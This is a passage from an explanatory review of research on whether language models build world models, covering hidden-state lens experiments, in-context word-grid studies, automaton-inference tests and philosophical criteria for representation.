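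To find out whether the model uses such steps, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one word for another. If c_spider and c_ant are the amounts of the two directions in the hidden state, the edit is

h ← h + (c_spider − c_ant)(v_ant − v_spider),

which exchanges the two amounts and leaves everything else alone. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions with randomly chosen replacements, the answer changed as predicted in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

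Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the numbers directly, by about 17% of the model's depth. If the direction for "ant" simply contained a bit of "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. The model therefore seems to use the animal before it has the answer.

An unwritten step can also be a word the model will write later. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 continued "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" before the model had written any of the second line. When the team replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme.

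A useful intermediate step should also work for more than one question. The team made the same swap, such as France for China, in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and made similar swaps with months, animals and number words. The answers changed as predicted in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 when the team doubled the strength of the edit. Countries worked best and number words worst. These results fall well short of showing a concept that every part of the model can use, although some failures may be due to the lens, which only has directions for single-token concepts.

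### What runs outside the J-space

The J-space accounts for at most about 10% of the variation in hidden states. To see what the rest does, the team showed Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

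Line lengths gave a similar result. The model breaks lines at about the right width, which requires some count of the characters, but no number appeared in the lens as it did this. When the team asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and changing the forties to the sixties changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. The same edit did not change where the model broke lines. A model can therefore track and use a quantity in a form that the lens doesn't detect, so an empty reading is not evidence that the information is missing.

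Reasoning about an unnamed concept depends mostly on the J-space, but perhaps not entirely. In another set of 90 two-step questions, the team built a representation of the middle step without the lens and split it in two. Swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer 61% of the time, and swapping the rest, which was much larger, changed it 28% of the time. The 28% fell to 6% when the team kept the J-space from changing in response to the swap.

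They also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every token. The most extensive version of this edit reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, the edit hurt performance much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. This fits the serial explanation of chain of thought.

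### Replications and objections

Anthropic published invited replies from outside researchers as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whose team had found that Othello-GPT represents the board linearly, replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another developer. He was persuaded that models have a working memory for intermediate results, but was less convinced by the finer details, some of which may have other explanations or may not hold in other models. He also expects the lens to miss important things and to produce many false positives.

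*Pranav Viswanath's Shortform* describes a related test on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. When Viswanath inserted the J-space part of a concept such as "elephant", the model reported it. The model did not report the remaining part, although that part still affected its behaviour. This supports the link between the J-space and what a model can report, and is further evidence that the model uses more than the J-space.

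The most disputed claim is the one in the title. In neuroscience, a "global workspace" is a shared store that makes information available to many brain processes at once, and some theories identify this with consciousness. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see close parallels but large differences. For example, the brain sustains a thought through feedback loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass. In *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects that the team dropped most of the theory's requirements to make it fit. He adds that an older method, which applies the output step directly to middle layers, already shows much of the same structure.

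Gurnee and colleagues say the same about the older method, though they found it less reliable. If anything, agreement between the two methods makes it more likely that the intermediate steps are real. The swap results don't depend on the question of consciousness either, since replacing "spider" changes the answer from 8 to 6 whatever one calls the place where it was.

A bigger limitation for the debate about world models is that the lens produces only a list of words. The list can include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them. Each step may also be retrieval, as in the chains that link France to Paris and Paris to its climate. But here the model linked the pieces without writing down the middle one. A model that gives only a final answer may therefore have reached it through intermediate steps, which neither the answer nor a written explanation has to mention.

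## A hidden grid of words learned from the prompt

Llama-2's map of the world and Claude's knowledge that Dallas is in Texas both came from training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, asked whether a language model can also build a map of something that exists only in its prompt. (The title is short for "in-context learning of representations".) They placed 16 unrelated words at random on a 4×4 grid, something like this:

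```
lamp    fork    cloud   piano
rope    apple   door    snow
glove   coin    train   leaf
milk    drum    brick   star
```

They then took a random walk on the grid, one step at a time and never diagonally. The prompt contained only the words along the way:

```
apple door snow piano cloud door train coin glove rope lamp fork apple ...
```

After the last "apple", the walk can continue to "fork", "rope", "door" or "coin". The team measured accuracy as the total probability that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B model assigned to valid next words. A model that divided the probability evenly among the 16 words would score about 0.2. As the prompt got longer, Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then much faster.

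### The grid in the hidden states

Park and colleagues looked for a map by averaging each word's hidden states over the last 50 tokens of the prompt and plotting the 16 averages along the two directions in which they differed most. The points showed no sign of the grid with a short prompt, but with a long one they formed a recognisable 4×4 grid in the later layers, somewhat stretched in the middle, where the walk passes most often.

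The layout could override the words' usual meanings. When the team arranged words on a ring with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides, the two words were still close together in layer 6 but almost opposite by layer 26. The effect was weaker for days of the week. Llama already represents them as a circle in calendar order, and this circle remained the most prominent pattern even when the team put the days on a ring in a different order. The new ring appeared in the next two directions. Llama still learned to predict the new neighbours, so the most prominent pattern in a plot need not be the one that matters for the task.

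As a measure of how well the hidden states fit the grid, the team used *Dirichlet energy*, the sum of squared distances between the hidden states of neighbouring words:

E = Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖², over all pairs of neighbours i and j.

The energy fell as the prompt got longer and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganises its representations, which lets it predict valid steps. They suggested that the model is in effect minimising the energy. They also proved that hidden states that minimise the energy without all collapsing to one point would produce this kind of plot.

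The order of events suggests that the map causes the predictions, but doesn't prove it. The team also reports that edits along the plotted directions affected accuracy in a preliminary intervention.

They considered a simpler explanation too, that the model copies words it has already seen next to the current one. They compared Llama with an imaginary copier that gets a step right as soon as the current word has appeared once before. With n words and a prompt of length l, its expected accuracy is

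1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l.

On a grid of 25 words, that gives 98% after only 100 words. Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster, which didn't fit this curve or the one for a copier that needs to see each word twice. But this rules out only copiers that work perfectly after one or two sightings. A real circuit might become more confident with each repetition, so its accuracy would rise more slowly.

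### Copying and mixing

Arditi argued for a copying explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). An induction circuit predicts B after A if B followed A earlier in the prompt. Consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours on the grid, so every word the circuit copies is a valid next step, and the model doesn't need a map of the grid to predict one.

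To test this, Arditi repeated the experiment with some of Llama's 1,024 attention heads switched off. The switched-off heads included previous-token heads and induction heads, the two kinds that make up induction circuits.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | – |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | – |
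| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | still visible |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | lost |

The fourth row is the most informative. The grid was still visible in the hidden states, but the model had lost most of its ability to predict the next step, so the grid alone can't be enough for accurate predictions. It could still contribute, since even without the induction heads, accuracy was about twice that of uniform guessing and kept rising with more context.

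The last row suggests where the grid comes from. A previous-token head adds information about each word to the hidden state of the next word, which on a random walk is always a neighbour. Averaged over many visits, a word's hidden state then contains the word itself plus a blend of its neighbours. In Arditi's simplified version, word i starts with a random vector e_i and ends up with

m_i = e_i + the average of e_j over its neighbours j.

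Four words in a line, 1–2–3–4, are enough to show the effect. Suppose that their starting vectors have length 1 and are all at right angles, so the similarity (dot product) of any two is 0. After one round of mixing,

m₁ = e₁ + e₂
m₂ = e₂ + ½e₁ + ½e₃
m₃ = e₃ + ½e₂ + ½e₄
m₄ = e₄ + e₃.

Words 1 and 2 now both contain e₁ and e₂, so their similarity is ½ + 1 = 1.5. Words 1 and 3 share only e₂, so their similarity is 0.5. Words 1 and 4 share nothing, so theirs is still 0. Similarity now decreases with distance along the line, although each word was mixed only with its immediate neighbours. The Dirichlet energy has also dropped from 6 to 2.

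When Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each, a single round of mixing produced a clear 4×4 grid in the plot. Llama's individual hidden states also looked mixed. For example, when "math" came after "plane", its hidden state tended to lie between the two words' average hidden states.

So neither the plot nor the falling energy requires the model to work out the grid as a whole. But Arditi acknowledges that the explanation has gaps. Real attention heads transform what they copy instead of just adding it. They are also active from the start of the prompt, so mixing alone doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many words.

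### Two graphs in one prompt

*Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) looked for evidence that could separate the two accounts. It gave the same Llama model prompts that switched between a walk on a 4×4 grid and a walk on a ring of 16 words, in stretches of 100 tokens. It concluded that copying and a representation of the overall structure operate side by side. Its four main pieces of evidence differ greatly in strength.

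Llama needed more context to learn the grid than the ring. The team attributes this to a bias against complicated structures, because listing the grid's 24 connections takes 96 bits and listing the ring's 16 takes 64. They argue that copying would not depend on the structure. But a model that only copied would also need more context for the grid, because the prompt would have to include 48 different steps (each connection in both directions) instead of 32.

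When the grid and the ring used the same 16 words in equal proportions, both shapes were visible in the hidden states, in directions at right angles. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying would have produced a single blend of the two. This is a good point against the simplest version of the mixing account, but they didn't confirm it by running Arditi's calculation on the combined walks. Their measure of fit, a normalised form of Dirichlet energy for which lower is better, also worsened from 0.785 with a short prompt to 0.828 with a long one.

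The other two pieces of evidence are interventions. In the first, the team paired ring and grid prompts that ended in the same word. They ran the model on the ring prompt but replaced the hidden state at the last word with the one from the grid prompt. They measured how far the model's preference moved from ring neighbours towards grid neighbours, with 1 meaning a complete shift. The shift was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30.

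The last figure is weak evidence because Llama has only 32 layers. By layer 30, the hidden state at the last word has nearly become the prediction, so replacing it would carry over the prediction however the model had made it. The team also found that the replacement favoured grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the last word in the ring prompt. But those pairs could have appeared in the grid prompt, so the inserted hidden state might contain words copied from there.

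The second intervention is more convincing. The team averaged the difference between hidden states from 1,000 grid prompts and 1,000 ring prompts to get a single direction, then added it to the hidden states of new ring prompts. At the highest strength, this moved the preference 45% of the way to the grid. A random direction of the same length moved it 2%, and a direction computed from shuffled labels had no effect. The team added the same direction whatever the last word was, so it can't contain a copied answer for each word. It may be a general signal for which graph applies, or it could just favour words in the middle of the grid, which a random walk visits more often. Predictions for pairs missing from the prompt were much harder to change this way.

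There is good evidence that models predict the next step mostly by copying, and weaker evidence that they also use a representation of the whole structure. Predicting neighbours is a poor test for such a representation, because copying alone is enough to do it.

### A map the model barely uses

A map should help with questions that nobody has answered in the prompt. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) followed the random walk with a new task:

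```
lamp → glove
cloud → train
snow → star
fork →
```

On the grid at the start of this section, each answer is two steps below the word in the question, so the last answer is "coin". The walk never moves two steps at once, so the model can't copy the answer from a pair of consecutive words. It has to combine what it has learned about the grid with a rule inferred from the examples.

The team tested four open models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, on grids and on words arranged in a line. In general, the hidden states came to match the layout, as they had in Llama. But the models did badly on the new task. They did best on the 4×4 grid, scoring about 40% on both one-step and two-step rules.

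Even 40% accuracy is not much better than guessing could achieve. For a one-step rule, picking a random neighbour from the walk would be right 33% of the time. The two-step prompts contained six example pairs, which used 12 of the 16 words. Since no word belongs to more than one pair, a model could rule out those 12 and the word in the question, and a guess among the remaining three would also be right 33% of the time.

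Accuracy was much higher when the prompt spelled out each word's coordinates, and some models got over 75% on the 4×4 grid, so the rule itself wasn't the main obstacle. The hidden states of words in the examples, such as "lamp" and "glove" above, matched the grid less well than those of the same words during the walk. The map apparently didn't carry over fully to the part of the prompt where the model needed it, which may help explain the errors.

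A much smaller change also made the models worse at predicting the next step. They predicted it reliably when the walk was the start of their own reply and they only had to continue it, but struggled when the same walk was in the user's message and they had to reply with the next word. Only a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the reply, and the hidden states during the walk matched the layout about equally well in both cases.

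Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert" because a researcher can decode them but the model doesn't use them for the task. By that standard, even if the word grid looks clear in a plot, it is not yet a world representation for the two-step task.

The team then tested whether written reasoning could make up for this. A patient person with pen and paper could list each word's neighbours, identify the four words with only two neighbours as the corners, and fill in the rest. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 all wrote long chains of thought before answering. Some did fairly well when the words formed a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids.

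Both Gemini models applied the rule almost perfectly when the prompt gave the coordinates, so their difficulty must have been in reconstructing the grid from the walk. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often mentioned a grid of the right size, which the team counted as correct even if the words were in the wrong places. Removing the written reasoning consistently hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro but sometimes helped Flash. Long reasoning therefore only partly solves the problem, at least in these models from 2025.

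### Demonstrations from other grids

Seven months later, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) reported a remedy that required no written reasoning: putting complete solved problems before the question. Each solved problem had its own walk and two-step examples, along with a correct answer. The words were names of fruit, placed differently on the grid each time, so the model couldn't reuse a word's position from an earlier problem.

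Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations, up to 32, in three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. It rose on all five layouts the team tried, including a triangular grid and one whose opposite edges were joined. Demonstrations helped even when they came from layouts other than the one in the question. Wrong answers in the demonstrations substantially lowered accuracy, unlike the random labels in Min's team's sentiment tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% with 32 demonstrations and its reasoning turned off. Demonstrations from other problems also raised the models' scores on ARC puzzles, website tasks and Othello moves.

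#### What changed inside the models

Matsutani and colleagues found little sign that the demonstrations gave the model a better map. They used a linear probe that turns each word's hidden state into coordinates and predicts that two words are neighbours if their coordinates are close. The probe worked about equally well with any number of demonstrations. Dirichlet energy and the relative positions of the words hardly changed either.

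The map did change its location in the space of hidden states. A probe trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them, and the two probes' directions overlapped little. The hidden states as a whole also moved in a direction nearly at right angles to the map. This shift is weak evidence by itself. Hidden states in Qwen3-4B have 2,560 dimensions and the map takes up only two, so even a random direction would typically be at about 88 degrees to it. The researchers therefore also rely on the probe's failure to transfer.

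To find out whether the answer depended on the map, they repeatedly erased the directions that encode it from the hidden states of the walk. As a control, they erased the same amount along random directions. These are the typical drops in the probability of the right answer for Qwen3-4B on the 4×4 grid, converted from the changes in log probability that they report:

| | Map erased | Random directions erased |
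|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 11% | 20% |
| 16 demonstrations | 10% | 5% |

Without demonstrations, erasing the map did less harm than random erasure, as expected if the model hardly uses the map. With 16 demonstrations, erasing the map did twice as much harm as random erasure. The harm from erasing the map increased relative to random erasure in all 15 combinations of model and layout, and the increase was statistically significant in 12.

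Matsutani and colleagues conclude that demonstrations make the model rely more on its map, but their figures support this only relative to random erasure. With demonstrations, random erasure did less harm in all 15 cases, while erasing the map did more harm in eight and less in seven. The demonstrations seem to have made the models more robust to damage in general, but less so to damage to the map. This still suggests that the map matters more, though less directly than a consistent rise in the harm from erasing it would have.

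#### Elimination

The models may also have learned from the demonstrations that an answer never repeats a word from the examples. To see how much this explains, the team shuffled the final walk, which removes the information about neighbours but keeps the words. The Qwen3 models did almost as well with the shuffled walk, so Matsutani and colleagues attribute a large part of the improvement to elimination.

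It can't be the whole explanation, because when a model did pick one of the three remaining candidates, it was right more than a third of the time, and larger models got better at this with more demonstrations. GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus also did clearly worse when the walk was shuffled, so they must have used the order of the words.

The models that clearly use the grid to answer are closed, so the researchers couldn't examine their hidden states. The interventions were on smaller open models, which got much of their improvement from elimination. Repeating the erasure on a large open model that does badly with a shuffled walk would close this gap in the evidence.

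### Discovering a hidden machine by asking questions

On the word grid, the model has to work with whatever walk it gets. Menaged, Lior and colleagues let models choose their own evidence. For *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (Menaged, Lior and colleagues, 2026), they hid a *finite automaton*, a simple machine that reads a string of letters one at a time and then accepts or rejects it. Here is one with two states:

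```
State 1 (start, reject):   a → state 1    b → state 2
State 2 (accept):          a → state 2    b → state 2
```

One hidden automaton, for example, accepts every string that contains at least one b. A model can query a hidden automaton in two ways. It can submit a string to find out whether the automaton accepts it, or submit a complete automaton to find out whether it is the same as the hidden one. If the two differ, the reply includes a string on which they disagree.

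Gemini 3.1 Pro identified this automaton in three questions. It first proposed a machine that rejects everything and received the counterexample "bba". It then proposed one that accepts everything and received the counterexample "aaa". Its third proposal, a machine that accepts any string containing a b, was correct. Two standard algorithms, L* and TTT, needed six and nine questions, respectively.

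Larger automata were much harder for the models. The team tested six models on 80 automata with two to nine states, allowing twice as many questions as the better of the two algorithms needed. The algorithms solved every case. With four or five states, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 85% of the time, but three models that didn't use written reasoning never did. With eight or nine states, no model succeeded more than 25% of the time. When Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded at that size, it used about 46% more questions than TTT.

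To find out why models failed, Menaged and colleagues gave the answers from failed attempts to algorithms that infer an automaton from a fixed set of examples. If one of these algorithms could find the automaton, the model had collected enough information but failed to put it together. This happened with every model, although the weaker ones more often hadn't asked the right questions. The models also lost track of what they had learned. After about 60 questions, some 20% of questions from even the most consistent model on this measure, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were redundant, meaning they repeated an earlier question or proposed an automaton that earlier answers had ruled out.

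Recalling a textbook method doesn't explain the successes. L* dates from 1987, so descriptions of it are very likely in the training data, but no model's sequence of questions matched that of L* or TTT. Gemini's proposals also sometimes had fewer states than its earlier ones, which never happens with either algorithm. Better retrieval would have helped, since a model that recalled L* and followed it exactly would have solved every automaton.

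A correct proposal is a complete written world model, with every state and every rule for moving between states. The test is unusually strict because a proposal fails if it is wrong about even one string. Unlike the word grid experiments, the test doesn't show what the hidden states contain.

The test may also underestimate what the models can do. They couldn't run code, and the software discarded their written reasoning after each question, keeping only the questions, proposals and answers. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when the software preserved its reasoning between moves. The models in this test had a similar handicap, because they had to work out a nine-state machine afresh before each question. The obvious next experiment is to repeat the test with their reasoning preserved.

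## What the cases share and where they differ

In each of the ten cases, some model does well on inputs it was not trained on. That alone doesn't distinguish between the rival explanations, so the table adds three harder tests: whether researchers can read the relevant structure from hidden states, whether the model uses it, and whether it helps with a new task. Two cases have two rows each because their findings support different conclusions.

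| Case | New inputs | Readable | Used | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot labels | Yes | Yes, as task vectors | Yes | Partly; depends on format |
| Linear functions | Yes, at ordinary input sizes | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Letter strings and ABA | Yes, in the newest models | Yes, for ABA | Yes, for ABA | Not tested for ABA |
| Grid puzzles | Yes, in the best systems | Weakly | Not tested | Each puzzle is one by design |
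| Chain of thought | Yes, in large models | Mostly in the text | Yes, the text | Mixed |
| Othello | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Taxi, random walks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Detours yes, long rides less so |
| Taxi, shortest paths | Yes | Position only | Hardly | No |
| Orbits | Yes | Force, roughly | Not tested | No |
| Places and dates | Probe only | Yes | Some evidence | Not tested |
| Unwritten steps | Yes | Yes | Yes, in most trials | Partly |
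| Word grid | Yes | Yes | Hardly, without demonstrations | Not without demonstrations |

"Not tested" counts neither for nor against a model. Where researchers ran the tests, results get weaker from left to right. Several models use a structure for the task they were trained on, but few clearly carry it over to another task.

### Two opposite errors

One error is to infer a world model from good performance alone. Vafa (2025) asked of the orbit study whether an AI model can "predict perfectly and still have a terrible world model." It can, because very different internal structures may give the same outputs on ordinary inputs.

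The two taxi models show that success on ordinary rides can reveal little about whether a model has a usable map. Suppose a model is equally likely to be the shortest-path model or the random-walk model. Both give valid routes on nearly all ordinary rides, so a valid route leaves the odds at about 1 to 1. If random detours replace 10% of the turns, the shortest-path model succeeds 8% of the time. The random-walk model succeeds about 97% of the time even when detours replace half its turns. A valid route with detours therefore moves the odds to about 12 to 1 in favour of the random-walk model, which has the usable map.

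The opposite error is to conclude from a model's failures that it has no world model. The random-walk model's illegal turns seemed to rule out a coherent map, but researchers later found one using interventions. Failures can also come from flaws in the test, as when the first probes on Othello were linear, or when software discarded GPT-6 Astra's reasoning between moves in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

### From lookup table to simulator

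Some disagreements persist because people mean different things by "world model". *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a range proposed by Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, who ranks models by the questions they can help answer. The examples are about the solar system:

| Kind of model | A question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Lookup table | Any question whose answer is already stored |
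| Map | Which planet is closest to the sun? |
| Orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets | If Mercury and Earth line up at noon today, where will they be at noon tomorrow? |
| Simulator | How would Earth's orbit change if the sun were 5% heavier? |

The last question has a definite answer. If the extra mass appeared suddenly, Earth would at first keep its speed v and its distance r from the sun. The average radius a of its new orbit follows from

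1/a = 2/r − v²/GM.

For a circular orbit with r = 1, v²/GM is 1 before the sun's mass increases by 5% and 1/1.05 after. The new semi-major axis is a ≈ 0.955, and the year shortens to about 332 days. An orrery can't produce this result because none of its gears corresponds to the sun's mass.

Mitchell classes the layouts found in models' representations of place names as maps, and a model's record of who is doing what in a story as something like an orrery. She knew of little evidence for detailed simulators. On this scale of maps, orreries and simulators, Othello-GPT and the random-walk taxi model are orreries, since they update a state with each move. The orbit model is also an orrery, because it was very accurate but failed on a question that a simulator should be able to answer.

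These models are all tools, and Mitchell points out that a tool needs a user. Inside a network, the only possible user is the rest of the network.

### Structural correspondence and exploitation

A *structural correspondence* matches internal states to outside things so that relations among the states preserve relations among the things, as distances on a street map preserve distances in a town. Such correspondences are easy to find. The philosopher Nicholas Shea imagines neurons whose slight differences in colour happen to line up with something in the environment. Because nothing in the brain responds to these colours, they don't represent anything. Shea therefore counts a correspondence as representation only if the system *exploits* it.

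Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, divides exploitation into two conditions:

- *Causal sensitivity*: later processing depends on the relations among the internal states.
- *Success relevance*: the system does its task well because those relations match this particular part of the world. Distances in a frog's neural activity might match distances between asteroids, but that wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies.

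Success relevance is hard to establish for language models, because Llama-2's layout of places matches both the Earth and the statistics of words. Williams suggests distorting the hidden states to fit one better and the other worse, then checking which change affects performance more. Capitals would be a good test, since "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra".

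None of the studies Williams reviews made this comparison, but Chen and colleagues (2023) came close. They pushed two smaller language models' hidden states for cities away from the true coordinates, and the models got markedly worse at naming each city's country. This tests whether models use their representations more directly than the experiment on Llama-2's individual neurons did. It also partly answers Marcus's objection to the Llama-2 maps in *Muddles about models*, that correlations are not causal models. But it doesn't show whether the models were using geography or word statistics that resemble it.

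What counts as success also depends on training. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people knew. "Warsaw" would still be the right continuation for a model trained only to predict text, but a mistake for one trained on human ratings of accuracy. On this view, two models with the same hidden states could in principle represent different things, which will seem strange to anyone who thinks the mechanism alone should determine what a model represents.

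### Harding's three criteria

The philosopher Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns similar ideas into tests. Hidden states h represent a property Z if they meet three criteria:

1. *Information.* The states carry information about Z, measured by I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), the amount by which knowing h reduces uncertainty about Z. A probe gives a lower bound. If a key is equally likely to be in a drawer or a pocket, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an average loss of 0.1 bits shows that h carries at least 0.9 bits.
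2. *Use.* Removing this information, while changing as little else as possible, makes the model worse at its task.
3. *Misrepresentation.* The states can be wrong about Z, and this can explain errors. A model might reject "John danced waltzes across the room" because it treats "waltzes" as a verb.

The first criterion is weak by itself. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age even though no system interprets them. The second criterion is more controversial because Harding defines use relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general and so less able to explain behaviour.

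### Causal powers and kinds of understanding

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) take five conditions from philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them. A model's internal states must carry information, have causal powers, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection.

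Causal powers matter most here because they are the condition that interventions test. The evidence for reasoning is weaker, and Goldstein and Levinstein themselves doubt that tracking an Othello board shows a causal grasp of physical processes.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, replace the yes-or-no question with three levels of understanding:

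- *Conceptual understanding* unites different descriptions of one thing. Researchers found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they amplified it to ten times its maximum, the model said that it was the bridge.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts and can update them, as Othello-GPT does with its board.
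- *Principled understanding* replaces many separate facts with the rule behind them.

Their main example of the third level is a one-layer transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap round after 112 as hours do on a clock. It first memorised its training examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Nanda's team found that it had learned one procedure for all 12,769 possible sums, which treats numbers as rotations and adds them. Each unit is 360/113 degrees, so 55 is about 175.2 degrees and 71 about 226.2. Together they make 401.4 degrees, or one full turn plus 41.4, the angle for 13. The network ran this calculation at several frequencies at once to tell neighbouring answers apart.

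### Othello and the word grid by two standards

Othello-GPT passes Harding's test. Probes can read the board from its hidden state, and editing that encoded board changes the model's moves as predicted. After such an edit, the hidden state encodes a board that doesn't match the real game, and the model's moves fit that wrong board, which is misrepresentation. On Andreas's scale, the model can answer the kind of question an orrery can answer, such as who owns D5 after 20 moves. There is no evidence that it could answer the kind that needs a simulator, such as which moves would be legal if trapped discs vanished instead of changing colour. Models that handled that variant had been trained on it.

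The word grid meets neither standard on the two-step task. A probe can recover the layout, but the erasure test gave no evidence that Qwen3-4B uses it without demonstrations. Questions such as "Which word is two steps below *fork*?" are only about the map, yet models did little better than guessing on them.

With 16 demonstrations, that test did suggest that the model uses the pattern to some extent, so the same kind of pattern may count as a representation with one prompt but not another. This favours Harding's decision to define representation relative to a task, since a general verdict on the grid would hide the difference.

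### The sceptical argument

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, defines world models as persistent, stable and updatable internal representations of a set of entities. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025), he argues that language models lack them. His main example is chess. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but made that move in a game. In a separate test, OpenAI's o3 made illegal moves within a few turns.

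Mitchell reaches a more cautious conclusion in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025). The first Othello study did not impress her, because its nonlinear probes might have computed the board state themselves. The linear probes changed her mind, and she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove that result. But after the "bag of heuristics" finding, the board representation seemed to her more like Ptolemy's epicycles than an orrery, because it predicts well but would not adapt to a 10-by-10 board.

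Put together, their case runs as follows, with the evidence that bears on each premise:

1. *A world model must be stable and general enough for unfamiliar situations.* The taxi and orbit cases show why this matters, since good predictions there came with poor transfer.
2. *Inside networks, researchers find many local rules instead.* Othello supports this. ABA and the linear functions count against it, because one procedure covers almost any words or any ordinary values of w.
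3. *Local rules break down in unfamiliar situations.* The shortest-path taxi model supports this, as do the small chain-of-thought models that failed on new pairs of operations and the shortcuts in grid puzzles.
4. *Large language models break down in the same way.* The word grid supports this. Letter strings did in 2024, but GPT-5.4 now solves them almost perfectly.
5. *So local rules, and not world models, explain most of what language models do.*

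The fourth premise has held up least well, and Marcus's use of it also risks inferring from a model's failure that it has no representation of the board. A model could also make an illegal move because it has a representation but failed to use it. Marcus accepted the Othello result as solid but knew of no success in a more complicated game, although Karvonen had already reported one for chess in 2024. Karvonen's model was trained only on chess games, however, so the result doesn't answer Marcus's point about ChatGPT.

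The third premise is more secure. Quanta Magazine gives robustness as the reason to want a coherent model even when a large set of heuristics works. However, a large enough set may cover most situations that anyone tests.

### The affirmative argument

Goldstein and Levinstein, together with Beckmann and Queloz, supply most of the opposing case:

1. *Predicting varied sequences rewards a network for tracking what produced them.* The taxi models trained on random walks support this, as do the transformers that learned a general method once they had seen enough linear functions. The orbit model limits it, because training rewards whatever predicts best, which may be an ellipse and not a force.
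2. *Trained networks contain patterns that match those hidden causes.* Othello, the taxi map, places and dates, and the word grid all support this. Grid puzzles do so weakly.
3. *The networks use some of these patterns.* Interventions support this for few-shot tasks, ABA, Othello, the random-walk taxi and unwritten steps. The word grid is the main exception.
4. *The patterns help where stored answers cannot.* The best evidence is Othello-GPT's correct moves on boards that no game can reach. Chains of thought show that a model can also get beyond stored answers by combining remembered facts, which makes success alone less telling.
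5. *So language models represent parts of the world and not only the statistics of text.*

A familiar objection is that language models are "stochastic parrots", trained only to predict the next word. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be a good way to predict the next word. This reply shows that models could represent the world, but the second and third premises are needed to show that they do.

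The two conclusions are compatible. A network could represent parts of the world, as proponents argue, and still produce most of its output using local rules, as sceptics argue.

### Whether local rules exclude a world model

Othello-GPT has both local rules and a representation of the board, so the sceptic's main objection is that the list of rules is too long. A long list of rules for particular squares won't transfer to a larger board, whereas a short general rule would.

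A network can also contain both kinds of solution. While a network was learning modular addition, Nanda's team could switch off either the general procedure or the memorised answers and test the other. The general procedure formed before training removed the memorised answers. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a model may use a world representation for one input and a heuristic for the next, depending on what works.

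Pressure to be economical may help determine whether a network learns an abstract model or a long list of rules. Mitchell suspects that people form abstract models partly because their memory and energy are limited, while a network with billions of weights can hold an enormous list of rules. This fits the addition experiment, where the general rule took over only when training penalised large weights, which discouraged memorisation. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) also gives a bias towards low complexity a central role in theory, along with the training task and the architecture.

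### What small models can show about large ones

Both sides rely heavily on Othello-GPT. *Does AI understand the world*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, concludes from Othello-GPT's representation of the board that there is "little doubt" language models build world models too. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* argues that language models more likely learn bags of heuristics.

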